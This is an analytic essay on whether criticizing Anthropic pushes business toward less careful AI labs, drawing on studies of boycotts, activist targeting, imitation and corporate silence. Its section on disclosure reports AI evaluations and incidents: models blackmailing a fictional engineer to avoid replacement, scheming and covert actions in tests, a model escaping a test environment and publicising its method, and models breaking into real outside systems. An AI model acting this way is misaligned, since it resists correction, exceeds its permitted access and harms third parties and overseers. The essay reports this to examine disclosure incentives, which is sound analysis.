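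With enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. If the leader gained its extra lead by speeding up the race, the benefit disappears once *k* falls to 0.5. If the rival also matches half of that extra progress by learning from the leader, the lead grows only to 0.3, and the benefit disappears once *k* falls to two-thirds. A careful lab can thus speed up the race somewhat and still reduce the danger if it pulls ahead, but if its rivals copy everything it does, it only brings the danger closer.

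The spending data makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's growth holds its rivals back. In February, Ramp found that Anthropic was mostly gaining businesses that kept paying OpenAI, and concluded that the race wasn't yet zero-sum. In July, OpenAI's sales to Slash's customers grew even as Anthropic's roughly tripled. If Anthropic can grow without taking much business from other labs, it can probably also lose some business without giving them much. That weakens both premise 4 and the case for having Anthropic at the frontier to crowd out worse companies.

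### Criticism that slows every lab

Premise 4 assumes that a rival can gain what the careful lab loses. If criticism delayed every lab equally, customers would have no reason to switch. In the two-team example, lowering each team's capability by 0.1 leaves the lead and the leader's safety level unchanged, while researchers get more time to make precautions work. Lowering each team's capability by a fifth would help less, because it would shrink the lead from 0.2 to 0.16. That would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 68%, unless the extra time made up for it.

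A minimum standard would do much more. Suppose a law forbids safety levels below 0.7. The rival's best score is now −0.1, so the leader can win with a safety level just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 10%. Criticism that helps pass such a law makes the leader safer without having to weaken or strengthen any particular lab.

The law would have to cover every serious competitor, though. In June, American restrictions held back Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, while Z.ai was free to launch GLM-5.2. Z.ai probably gained more from the launch itself than from its rivals' absence, but a year-long freeze would give developers a much stronger reason to switch than an 18-day one. Pause campaigners ask for a worldwide halt partly to avoid this problem. They could still end up delaying only the labs most willing to listen to them, and then premise 4 would apply after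 all.

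## Why campaigners target reputable firms, and whether the rest follow

Campaigners who want every lab to slow down still have to choose which one to criticize first. Research on boycotts suggests that campaigners often target companies with good reputations. If critics of AI do the same, premise 3 gets some support, because a careful lab could lose more than a reckless one by being attacked more often. It could also lose more because each attack hurts it more, but the research on share prices and politicians gave mixed evidence about that.

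Critics reply that attacking Anthropic could eventually make xAI safer too, if other labs copy whatever the first one concedes. Whether they do depends on which lab concedes and why.

### Good firms as targets

Companies often publicize their good works in the hope that activists will leave them alone. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) used data on boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 to test whether such publicity and a good reputation protect a company or attract attacks. According to Sharon Gilad's review for Jotwell, King and McDonnell counted how often companies had announced socially responsible activities in the six months before a boycott. Companies that made more of these announcements and companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott.

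King and McDonnell offer two explanations for why activists target reputable companies. A company that presents itself as responsible creates expectations, so people notice when it behaves badly, and its image suffers more. Activists also get more publicity for their cause by attacking a company that people admire.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* gives the campaigners' own explanation, which is that they singled out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. That complaint would not apply to a rival that never promised anything. A second explanation is Anthropic's fame, since any lab as famous would attract the same attention.

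Gilad is not surprised that activists target reputable companies, because a company's reputation mostly reflects its commercial success. She is more troubled by the finding about companies that announce a lot of good works, unless those companies don't actually behave better than others. This exception matters for AI labs because King and McDonnell measured what companies said about themselves, but whether a lab is careful depends on what it does.

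Most of what safety advocates do resembles everyday criticism more than boycotts. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, collected 8,054 criticisms of 451 very large companies in the media and online from 2006 to 2009. Companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of firms with good social and environmental ratings, were about five percentage points more likely to attract criticism in a given year. That difference is small, given that about 72% of companies attracted some criticism. It is also uncertain, because the estimate is only 1.6 times its standard error and being in the index made no clear difference to severe criticism. Owning a top brand raised the chance of criticism by 17 percentage points.

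Some critics do target the worst companies. Breitinger and Bonardi cite a study of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment at 600 American companies in the 1990s, in which companies with worse social records received more. They also summarize *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009), which examined 552 environmental campaigns against 273 American companies between 1988 and 2003. Larger and more visible companies were more likely to be targets, and polluting industries seem to have attracted more campaigns. Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists prefer to target companies with little cash, because a rich company can pay lawyers and publicists to fight back.

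There is much stronger evidence that activists choose big, famous companies than that they choose virtuous ones. Anthropic is now both. In 2024, when it was far smaller than OpenAI, most of the safety criticism it received stayed on forums, while criticism of OpenAI appeared in newspapers. The loudest attacks on Anthropic came after it became the most valuable startup in the world. Nobody seems to have counted safety criticisms lab by lab, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic gets more than its size would explain.

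### Choosing a target that will yield

Activists may also prefer a careful company because they expect it to give in. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism And Nonmarket Strategy*, worked out the logic in a mathematical model. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the company agrees, and threatens harm if it refuses. The company is responsive with probability *p*. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses whatever the activist offers. A responsive company agrees if

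$$\pi(x_D) + r \ge \pi(x_0) - h$$

Here *x*₀ is what the company does now, *x<sub>D</sub>* is what the activist demands, and π is the company's profit under each. The reward is *r* and the harm is *h*. The activist bears a cost to deliver either one, which in Baron and Diermeier's worked example rises with the square of the amount.

If every other number in that case is set to 1, the best reward is always 0.5, and the rest depends on how likely the company is to be responsive:

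| Chance that the company is responsive | Improvement demanded | Harm threatened | Activist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

The units are arbitrary, but a campaign against the most responsive company is worth 16 times as much to the activist as one against the least responsive. The most responsive company also faces the harshest threat, because it will probably agree, and the activist has to carry out a threat only if the company refuses.

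This is fairly good theoretical support for premise 3. It also means that companies benefit from looking tough. A company could instead improve before anyone attacks it, but that helps only if the activist then leaves it alone rather than treating the improvement as the new starting point and demanding more.

The result changes when an activist can choose among several companies. Each company then has a reason to improve enough to send the activist elsewhere, which Baron and Diermeier call a race to the top. In Anthropic's theory of the same name, rivals improve to win recruits and customers, but in the model they improve because they fear being the next target. This works only if campaigners are willing to move on to whichever company has fallen behind. If they attack Anthropic whatever its rivals do, the rivals don't have this reason to improve.

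Which firm activists attack may also depend on how easily customers can switch between rivals. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* models this choice with two rival firms. In the model, activists tend to attack the firm more inclined to regulate itself when the rivals sell distinct products, and the firm less inclined to do so when the products are nearly interchangeable, as in commodity markets.

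Petrol is almost perfectly interchangeable, and Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, describes a petrol boycott that fits the prediction. In May 2001, Greenpeace and other groups launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil, which sells petrol in Europe as Esso, because it refused to accept that burning oil causes global warming. On their website, the groups held all oil companies responsible but said Esso stood out by far, and they contrasted it with companies like BP that had accepted the science. BP had set a target for cutting emissions and built a large solar business. Greenpeace's deputy executive director had called it one of "the good guys in this industry".

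But BP's reputation did not protect it for long. When it sought permission to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, activists used its green image against it. A Greenpeace campaigner said BP's branding had motivated the group to make the company keep its "implicit promises". In November 2002, BP left the lobbying group that was trying to open the refuge to drilling. Environmentalists had punished the laggard and pressed the leader within about two years, so campaigners don't necessarily have to choose between them.

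AI models are partly interchangeable, though less so than petrol. Most of Anthropic's business customers also pay OpenAI and could move work between the two, but developers have strong preferences about which model writes better code. The theory therefore doesn't firmly predict which lab activists will attack.

A good reputation also doesn't guarantee that a company will yield. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* describes McDonnell's research on 221 boycotted companies, in which those with excellent reputations responded by raising their charitable giving by up to 30%. That may repair a company's image, but it isn't what the boycotters asked for. King found in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism* that boycotts were more likely to succeed against companies with already damaged reputations and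 falling sales. Anthropic's sales are growing very fast, so by that standard it would be a difficult target.

### Whether other companies copy a concession

In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford studied how large American companies came to offer health benefits to employees' same-sex partners, which was controversial in the 1990s. Activists pressed companies to offer the benefits. When a company with a history of resisting activists adopted the benefits, other companies were more likely to follow than when the adopter had a history of giving in. The title refers to President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, which people who distrusted China could accept more easily from a committed anti-communist than from a president they considered soft.

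The explanation is that other companies learn more when a company that normally refuses gives in, because that company must have found some reason to change its mind. They learn little about whether the new practice is a good idea from a company that gives in to everyone.

How activists win a concession also affects whether others follow. Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2015), in *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion*, studied American colleges that adopted a disputed policy of penalizing suppliers over sweatshops. Some adopted it after disruptive protests on their own campus, some after activists presented them with evidence, and some without any activism. Colleges that had not been targeted were less likely to copy a decision that followed disruption, presumably because it looked like surrender.

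Together with Baron and Diermeier's model, these findings create a problem for critics of Anthropic. The most responsive lab may be the easiest to win a concession from, but its concession may also be the least likely to persuade its rivals. Anyone at xAI who already thinks Anthropic worries too much will learn little from another concession.

How serious this is depends partly on how many companies there are to persuade. Suppose that campaigners have an 80% chance of changing a responsive company and a 20% chance of changing a resistant one. Suppose also that the responsive company's example persuades each of its peers with a probability of 5%. These numbers are invented. In an industry with five other companies, the campaign against the responsive company changes one company on average:

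$$0.8 \times (1 + 5 \times 0.05) = 1$$

To do as well, a campaign against the resistant company would need its example to persuade each peer with a probability of 80%, which is 16 times as high. Among 500 companies, about 21% would be enough. Briscoe and Safford studied hundreds of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so in AI the direct effect of a concession matters more and imitation less. The calculation treats all companies as equally important, though. If most of the danger comes from the resistant one, changing it is worth more than changing a lab that is already fairly careful.

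Companies can also respond to an attack on a rival before anyone concedes. Amer and Bonardi's *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks* (2023) studied the 350 largest British companies and found that environmental attacks on one company led others in its industry to improve, but only those in the middle of the industry's environmental rankings. In their theory, improving reduces the damage from a future attack but also makes a company a more attractive target. The reduction in damage is large enough to make improving worthwhile only for companies in the middle.

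If labs behave the same way, an attack on Anthropic might make OpenAI, Google or Meta more careful but have no effect on xAI or DeepSeek, the labs people usually mean by "reckless competitors". A safer OpenAI would still reduce the harm from Anthropic losing customers, since most of them would probably go to OpenAI.

### Protests against Walmart and the shops that Target opened

The best evidence on how attacking one firm affects a rival's plans comes from American discount stores. Yue, Rao and Ingram (2013), in *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations*, collected every proposal Walmart and Target made to open a store from 1998 to 2008. Walmart made 2,049 proposals, faced 805 protests and opened 1,234 stores. Target, which sells slightly more upmarket goods and had a better image, made 1,110 proposals, faced 74 protests and opened 1,046 stores. In more than three-quarters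 of the places where Target proposed a store, Walmart had proposed one nearby in the previous three years, so Target could see what happened to Walmart's proposal before making its own.

Yue and colleagues then estimated how protests against Walmart over three years affected the chance that Target would propose a store within 15 miles:

| What happened to Walmart | Target's chance of proposing a store |
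|---|---|
| More of its proposals met protests | Rose |
| Protesters complained about Walmart in particular | Rose |
| Protesters complained about big stores in general | Fell, but not clearly once other features of the protests were included |
| Protesters sought a legal limit on store size | Fell |
| Local groups led the protests | Fell |
| Unions led the protests | No clear change |
| Walmart withdrew more often | Fell, once other features were included |

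The effects were strongest where Target had no local experience. There, each extra protest with complaints specific to Walmart raised Target's chance of proposing a store by about 1.6 percentage points, and each extra protest led by local people lowered it by about two points. Target apparently saw complaints about Walmart as an opportunity and ignored the unions, whose national leaders opposed Walmart nearly everywhere. It took local opposition more seriously because the same people might refuse to shop at Target, and a size limit on stores would have kept Target out too.

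This is some of the strongest evidence for premise 4 from any industry. When people attacked one company for its own faults, its closest rival pursued the business. A critic who says only that Anthropic is dishonest may give OpenAI's sales staff a similar opportunity, much more so than one who wants a law covering every lab.

But in the Walmart case the company under attack had the worse image, while people who want to spare Anthropic worry that attacking a better-regarded company will help a worse one. Yue and colleagues tested this reverse case and found that Walmart was less likely to propose a store where people had protested against Target, even when the complaints were specific to Target. Perhaps Walmart reasoned that a town that rejected Target would certainly reject Walmart. This result is less secure because there were only 74 protests against Target, but it suggests that a company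 with a bad reputation may not gain much when people attack one with a good reputation, and xAI can hardly present itself to a worried customer as the responsible alternative to Anthropic.

### What AI labs have copied from one another

Anthropic introduced the most widely copied safety practice, the responsible scaling policy, in September 2023 without a campaign against it. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This fits the finding that voluntary decisions spread best, and Anthropic can fairly cite it as an example of its race to the top. But the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks. Some companies may therefore have adopted frameworks in response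 to governments rather than to copy Anthropic.

Labs may copy weak provisions as well as strong ones. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025.

The clearest case of criticism spreading from one lab to another began at OpenAI. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and within a week the company was telling former employees that it would release them from the agreement.

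Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though in severance deals and without threatening shares that people had already earned. At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had bound some former employees to agreements they could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied within days that the company had recognized that routine use of these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. He also said that some of the old agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Former employees disputed this, saying that the secrecy was explicit and that Anthropic had refused at least one request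 to change it.

If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic began to change about two weeks after the Vox report and a month before critics exposed its own agreements. In that case, criticism of the less careful lab improved the more careful one, the reverse of the race to the top. But Anthropic announced nothing publicly until Habryka wrote about it, so people who had already signed would have had little reason to think they could speak. It took direct criticism of Anthropic to get them a public promise. If critics had attacked only OpenAI, Anthropic might have changed its new contracts without freeing the people who had signed the old ones.

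A related reform spread much less. After the scandal, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, which explained how staff were supposed to raise concerns. More than a year later, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its policy in full. The other companies could easily conclude that they didn't need to do the same because they had no scandal to answer for.

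Even xAI, which had one of the worst safety ratings, has sometimes responded to criticism. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, and The Midas Project publicized the delay. In July, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained in public. xAI published both documents in August. New European rules for large AI models took effect that month, so criticism may not have been the only cause. Publishing the documents did not make xAI a careful lab, and its safety rating later fell sharply. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that only careful labs respond to criticism.

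### What Anthropic has changed after criticism

Anthropic often responds to criticism. Besides changing its severance agreements, it reversed a feature of Fable 5 that covertly throttled AI researchers' work. It also withdrew part of what it had told Congress about its models' attacks on outside companies, and promised to fix the draft bill that leaked in October. In each case critics identified a specific problem that Anthropic could correct without giving up much revenue or falling behind competitors.

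Anthropic has been less willing to meet demands that require larger sacrifices. After critics attacked it for dropping its pause commitment, it clarified only that it remained free to pause, which is much weaker than a promise to do so. Years of complaints that it was pushing the frontier did not stop it from releasing some of the most capable models in the world. This fits the model of activism, in which even a responsive company refuses a demand if complying would hurt it more than the harm campaigners threaten.

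The training delay of November 2026 could be an exception. On 30 November, 12 days after *The MisAnthropic Statement* came out, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January to improve safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. If critics caused it, it was probably the most expensive concession they had ever won from the company.

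The timing is weak evidence that they did. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in September, two months before the statement, and a company that asks its rivals to slow down is more convincing if it has done so itself. Employees who had signed the July letter or endorsed Coxon's warning were also pressing for caution from inside. The share sale had also made a delay easier to afford. Amodei's denial rules out a particular accident as the cause, but he may have been responding to staff, critics, his own worries or some mixture of them.

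Records of when Anthropic first discussed the delay would help show what caused it. If managers had planned it in October, the statement can't have been the cause, though earlier criticism might have been. If they decided in the last week of November and discussed the statement while deciding, critics would have a much stronger claim to have influenced the delay.

The reason for the delay could also affect whether rivals follow. They already expect caution from Anthropic, so the delay is less surprising than the same decision would be from Meta. But if they believe Anthropic chose to delay because of worrying findings in its own research, they have some reason to consider a delay themselves. If they believe it gave in to a campaign, they can treat the delay as Anthropic's public relations problem. Critics who claim the delay as a victory may therefore make rivals less likely to follow.

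## Whether criticism makes labs disclose less

In the incentive version of the argument, rivals that watch critics attack Anthropic learn to keep their own alarming test results private. Safety ratings, news stories and many of the critics' own complaints rely on documents that labs chose to publish. If labs published less, outsiders would find it harder to spot a dangerous model or a broken promise.

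Researchers have studied a similar worry about greenhushing, where companies deliberately say less than they could about their environmental efforts, often to avoid criticism.

### Telling silence from having nothing to say

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define the more familiar practice of greenwashing as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. A greenwasher doesn't have to lie. In their example, the cruise line Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems when it had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships. The AI equivalent is safetywashing, which means using talk of safety to gain trust that a company's conduct does not earn.

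A company that says nothing may be greenhushing, or it may have no efforts to describe. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) calls these companies "silent green" and "silent brown" respectively. They look the same from outside, so a researcher needs another record of what each company does. The study compared environmental audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites. The businesses communicated only 30% of their sustainable practices, and just one website mentioned climate change. The owners worried that guests would feel guilty, or that cynical guests would think them hypocrites. Activists had little to do with their silence.

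The comparison with AI is imperfect, because greenhushing companies hide good news, while safety advocates mostly want labs to disclose bad news. But a report that a model deceived its testers is both, since it reveals a danger and shows that the lab looked for one. A lab that publishes no such finding may have withheld it or, worse, may never have run the test.

### Who goes quiet when activists check

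Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model of how companies respond when activists punish selective claims. In the model, a company has two projects, each with probability *r* of turning out well for the environment. The manager learns each result early with probability θ and can publish or withhold it, but can't lie about it.

If a manager knows of one success and one failure but reports only the success, the activists may investigate. If they discover the failure, they start a campaign that costs the company money. They don't punish a manager who reports both results or says nothing.

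Suppose that a success is worth 100 and a failure nothing, and that the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result early. Activists have a 25% chance of exposing a selective report, and exposure costs the company 200, so the expected penalty for selective reporting is 50. The table uses Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to show what the company is worth after each choice.

| Projects that succeed | Expected penalty | Report both | Report only the success | Say nothing |
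|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 100 | **118** | 35 |
| 30% | 50 | **100** | 80 | 35 |
| 90% | 0 | 100 | **182** | 164 |
| 90% | 50 | 100 | 140 | **155** |

Without activists, both companies report only the success. The threat of a campaign makes the company with the poor record report everything, while the one with the good record reports nothing.

The good company gains from silence because investors think well of it. If it reports one success and they believe it doesn't yet know the other result, they value it at 100 + 90 = 190, or 140 after the expected penalty. If it says nothing, they mostly assume it has learned nothing yet, and value it at about 155. If it reports both results, its value falls to 100, because investors then know the second project failed.

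This is good theoretical support for the incentive version, since the better company is the one that stops disclosing. But it depends on investors believing that the company might not know its own results. If they thought the manager had a 95% chance of knowing each result, silence would be worth only about 62, and a large enough penalty would make the good company report both. Frontier labs are closer to the 95% case. People know that Anthropic tests its models, so a system card with nothing about deception would look suspicious.

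The model also includes no penalty for admitting a failure, but AI labs may face one. Suppose the company with the poor record got bad press for admitting its failure, and this lowered the value of reporting both results by more than 20, to below 80. The company would then be better off reporting only the success and risking exposure. Critics are therefore most likely to cause secrecy when they attack a lab for what it found rather than for hiding it.

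### How companies respond to scrutiny

Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis came closest to testing whether campaigns make companies disclose less. From 1999 to 2014, they followed companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which lists companies rated highly for sustainability. The Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush* reports that companies became less likely to publicize their membership after boycotts, protests or other threats to their reputations. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, for instance, stopped mentioning its membership for two years after an environmental group sued it over a planned campus near Austin, Texas.

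Over the same period, the share of the index's members that publicized their membership rose from 15% in 1999 to 78% in 2014, Carlos and Lewis write in LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence*. Activists may have quietened some companies for a while, but they didn't stop publicizing membership from becoming more common.

Advanced Micro Devices also kept quiet about an honour, so its case is weak evidence about whether companies under attack hide bad news. Lyon and Maxwell cite evidence that such companies may disclose more instead. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon had to explain the accident to its shareholders, but its competitors wrote more too. Lyon and Maxwell also cite a study that found the same pattern after each of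 five major environmental incidents.

The two findings are compatible if companies under attack boast less and explain more. For example, a lab might drop its slogans about responsibility and publish longer accounts of its risks, which most safety advocates would welcome.

Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* compares 4,750 companies in 45 countries. They published a later version with Yanhua Zhou in 2016. To measure selective disclosure, the paper compares the share of environmental indicators each company reported with the same share weighted by environmental damage. A company that reported 81% of its indicators, but only 51% after weighting, was selective because it left out the indicators that measured the most damage.

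Companies that did more damage were less selective about what they disclosed, presumably because more people were watching them. Having more environmental groups in a country made no difference to selectivity overall, but it widened the gap between more and less damaging companies. That fits Lyon and Maxwell's model fairly well, since activists seem to get the most candour from the worst companies. It also implies that cleaner companies in those countries were, if anything, more selective, which gives some support to the worry that criticism makes careful labs disclose less.

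More recent evidence is harder to interpret. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) covers 1,512 large companies from 2003 to 2022. Disclosure rose with a company's internal efforts up to a point, then fell among the most active companies. But that turning point varied greatly with the statistical method. On a scale of internal effort from 0 to 1, it was about 0.80 in the simpler analyses and 0.45 after accounting for each company's disclosure the year before. In some comparisons, the most active companies disclosed the most.

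Among companies making the same internal effort, those with no public controversies also disclosed slightly less than those with many. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* interprets this as reputable companies protecting their good names. But it could equally mean that companies in public trouble disclose more, which is the opposite of what the incentive version predicts. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time.

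The surveys that made greenhushing famous are weaker evidence. *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (South Pole, 2024) covers more than 1,400 companies with dedicated sustainability staff. In 9 of 14 sectors, most companies said they were deliberately communicating less about the climate. The survey's widely quoted figure of 58% leaves out companies that found communication easier than before. South Pole, a climate consultancy that develops carbon credits, also has a commercial interest in how companies talk about their climate plans.

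NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing* objects that nobody checked the companies' answers. The institute found no sign of greenhushing in its own analyses of more than 70 corporate climate strategies. Danone, Nestlé and others had dropped carbon neutrality claims they couldn't support, and some had replaced them with specific targets. The public is better informed when a company stops making a bad claim, even though the company says less.

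Some quiet companies may also have little good to report. In *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, Khan, Acuti and colleagues examined 300 hotels and found that greenhushing was especially common among the less sustainable ones. Marketers said they feared accusations of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices. Criticism may silence such a hotel, but the hotel could also respond by improving.

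### The blackmail test

AI has had one very public test of whether bad press punishes labs for candour. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4. In one experiment, researchers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. They designed the scenario so that the model had little choice but to accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as a more capable model with the same values.

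The card contained other uncomfortable findings. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic also warned that, with the right tools and instructions, the model might lock out users it suspected of serious wrongdoing and email the press or the police.

The blackmail made headlines around the world. TechCrunch's headline reported that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", but omitted that the company and the engineer were invented. Many software developers were angrier at the idea that a product might report them. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who had described that behaviour on social media, deleted his post and said people were taking it out of context. This is a small but clear case of criticism removing a disclosure. The backlash made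 one researcher more careful, but the finding stayed in the official system card.

Anthropic did not disclose less in its formal reports. A month later, it published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a larger version of the blackmail experiment covering 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the fictional executive in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in about 80%. Anthropic's rivals had avoided the first round of headlines by not publishing such a test, but this protected them for only a month. As long as outsiders can test a released model, its developer can't keep that kind of behaviour secret for long.

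Later system cards were longer and still contained awkward findings. The card for Opus 4 and a smaller model was about 120 pages long, and the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 was more than 200. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on tests of misconduct but often recognized that it was being tested, which made the improvement less reassuring. In April 2026 the company described how an early version of Mythos had escaped from a sealed test environment when a researcher told it to try. The model then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

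Competitors did not obviously disclose less either. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The next month, OpenAI and Apollo reported that several leading models, including OpenAI's own, sometimes took covert actions against their instructions in tests. OpenAI could easily have kept that research private if the blackmail headlines had frightened it.

Still, a lab might have dropped an experiment or softened a paragraph because of the headlines, and nobody outside would know. The length of a card is also poor evidence of candour, since a lab can bury an important result on page 170. The public record rules out a general retreat from disclosure by Anthropic, but not small omissions there or at other labs.

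Candour can also protect a company. In a November 2025 interview with CBS, Amodei compared keeping quiet about AI's dangers to the conduct of cigarette and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and didn't say so. An executive who expects the truth to come out eventually may prefer to disclose it now and accept a brief period of bad press.

### Models that broke into real systems

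The security incidents of 2026 gave labs a stronger reason to keep quiet, because the victims were real. OpenAI admitted in July that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

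Meta and Google confirmed these incidents after seeing how people reacted to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is some evidence against the incentive version, though they may have had little choice. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so any lab that stayed silent risked having its victim disclose the incident first. A lab can much more easily hide a worrying result that never leaves its own computers.

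Criticism seems to have improved Anthropic's account of what happened. The company walked back its letter to Congress, which had blamed the configuration error. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Critics of the letter could object to its excuse without attacking Anthropic for disclosing the incidents.

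Anthropic also kept disclosing safety information after the uproar that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, and pointed to a threat report from a few weeks earlier. Amodei counted the company's extensive reports and system cards among the things it had done for safety at a commercial cost.

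### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers many more topics than system cards do. The index scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The last column of the table comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025).

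| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | n/a | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | n/a | n/a | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | about 40 |

Anthropic had received the worst press for a candid safety report, yet its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by only 5 points between the last two editions, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The researchers also made the questions harder, so some of the decline may reflect the new scoring.

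The scores of Anthropic's rivals fell further than its own, and supporters of the incentive version could reply that they expected only the rivals to disclose less. But the timing doesn't fit Meta, whose score fell the most among the three big rivals. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, more than a month before the blackmail headlines, without the kind of detailed technical report it had published for earlier models. Much of the index also concerns training data, computing power and other matters that have little to do with alarming test results.

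This edition came out before the fight over Anthropic's scaling policy and the criticism of autumn 2026, so it can't show how labs responded to either. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index still gave Anthropic the top grade for sharing information, but it also came out before Coxon's resignation.

### Other reasons to stay silent

Competition explains much of labs' secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Rivals could have copied the details. Safety advocates generally don't want labs to publish everything either, because an exact account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help people misuse it.

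Time pressure also gives labs a reason to disclose less, because testing a model thoroughly and writing up the results takes weeks of skilled work. In the spring of 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that the model wasn't at the frontier. Both decisions came before the Opus 4 headlines, so fear of similar coverage can't explain them.

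Legal risk can make companies disclose less even without pressure from activists. After Canada tightened its rules against greenwashing, a KPMG lawyer said in National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing* that the vast majority of companies had removed or heavily revised their environmental disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *‘Greenhushing’ Emerges as Anti-ESG Pressures Mount for Companies* (2025) reports that American companies face lawsuits both for saying too much about their environmental and social goals and for saying too little.

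Some companies keep quiet about their environmental work, or "greenhush", to avoid attention from politicians who want them to do less of it. In Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025), an employee of a large American company with many electric vehicles explains why it refused an interview: "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." *Sounds of silence* (Hulbert, 2026) describes a study in which up to a quarter of companies greenhushed, and also attributes the silence to fear of attention from the Trump administration.

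AI labs have a similar reason for caution. A lab that publishes frightening results may, as Anthropic has, annoy officials who think talk of extinction is nonsense, and safety advocates could not prevent that by being kinder. But companies that disclose less don't necessarily do less. Trellis cites a survey of 75 companies in which 85% had kept or expanded their sustainability programmes. A lab could likewise keep testing its models but stop disclosing the results. That would be safer than not testing, but outsiders would be unable to check the results.

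### What disclosure laws change

A legal duty to publish makes silence less attractive because every competitor has to publish its embarrassing results too. It also weakens another reason to stay quiet. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a quiet company benefits because investors think it may not know its own results. If a law requires every lab to assess its models and publish a summary, a lab that leaves out a result appears to be hiding it.

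California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of this. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

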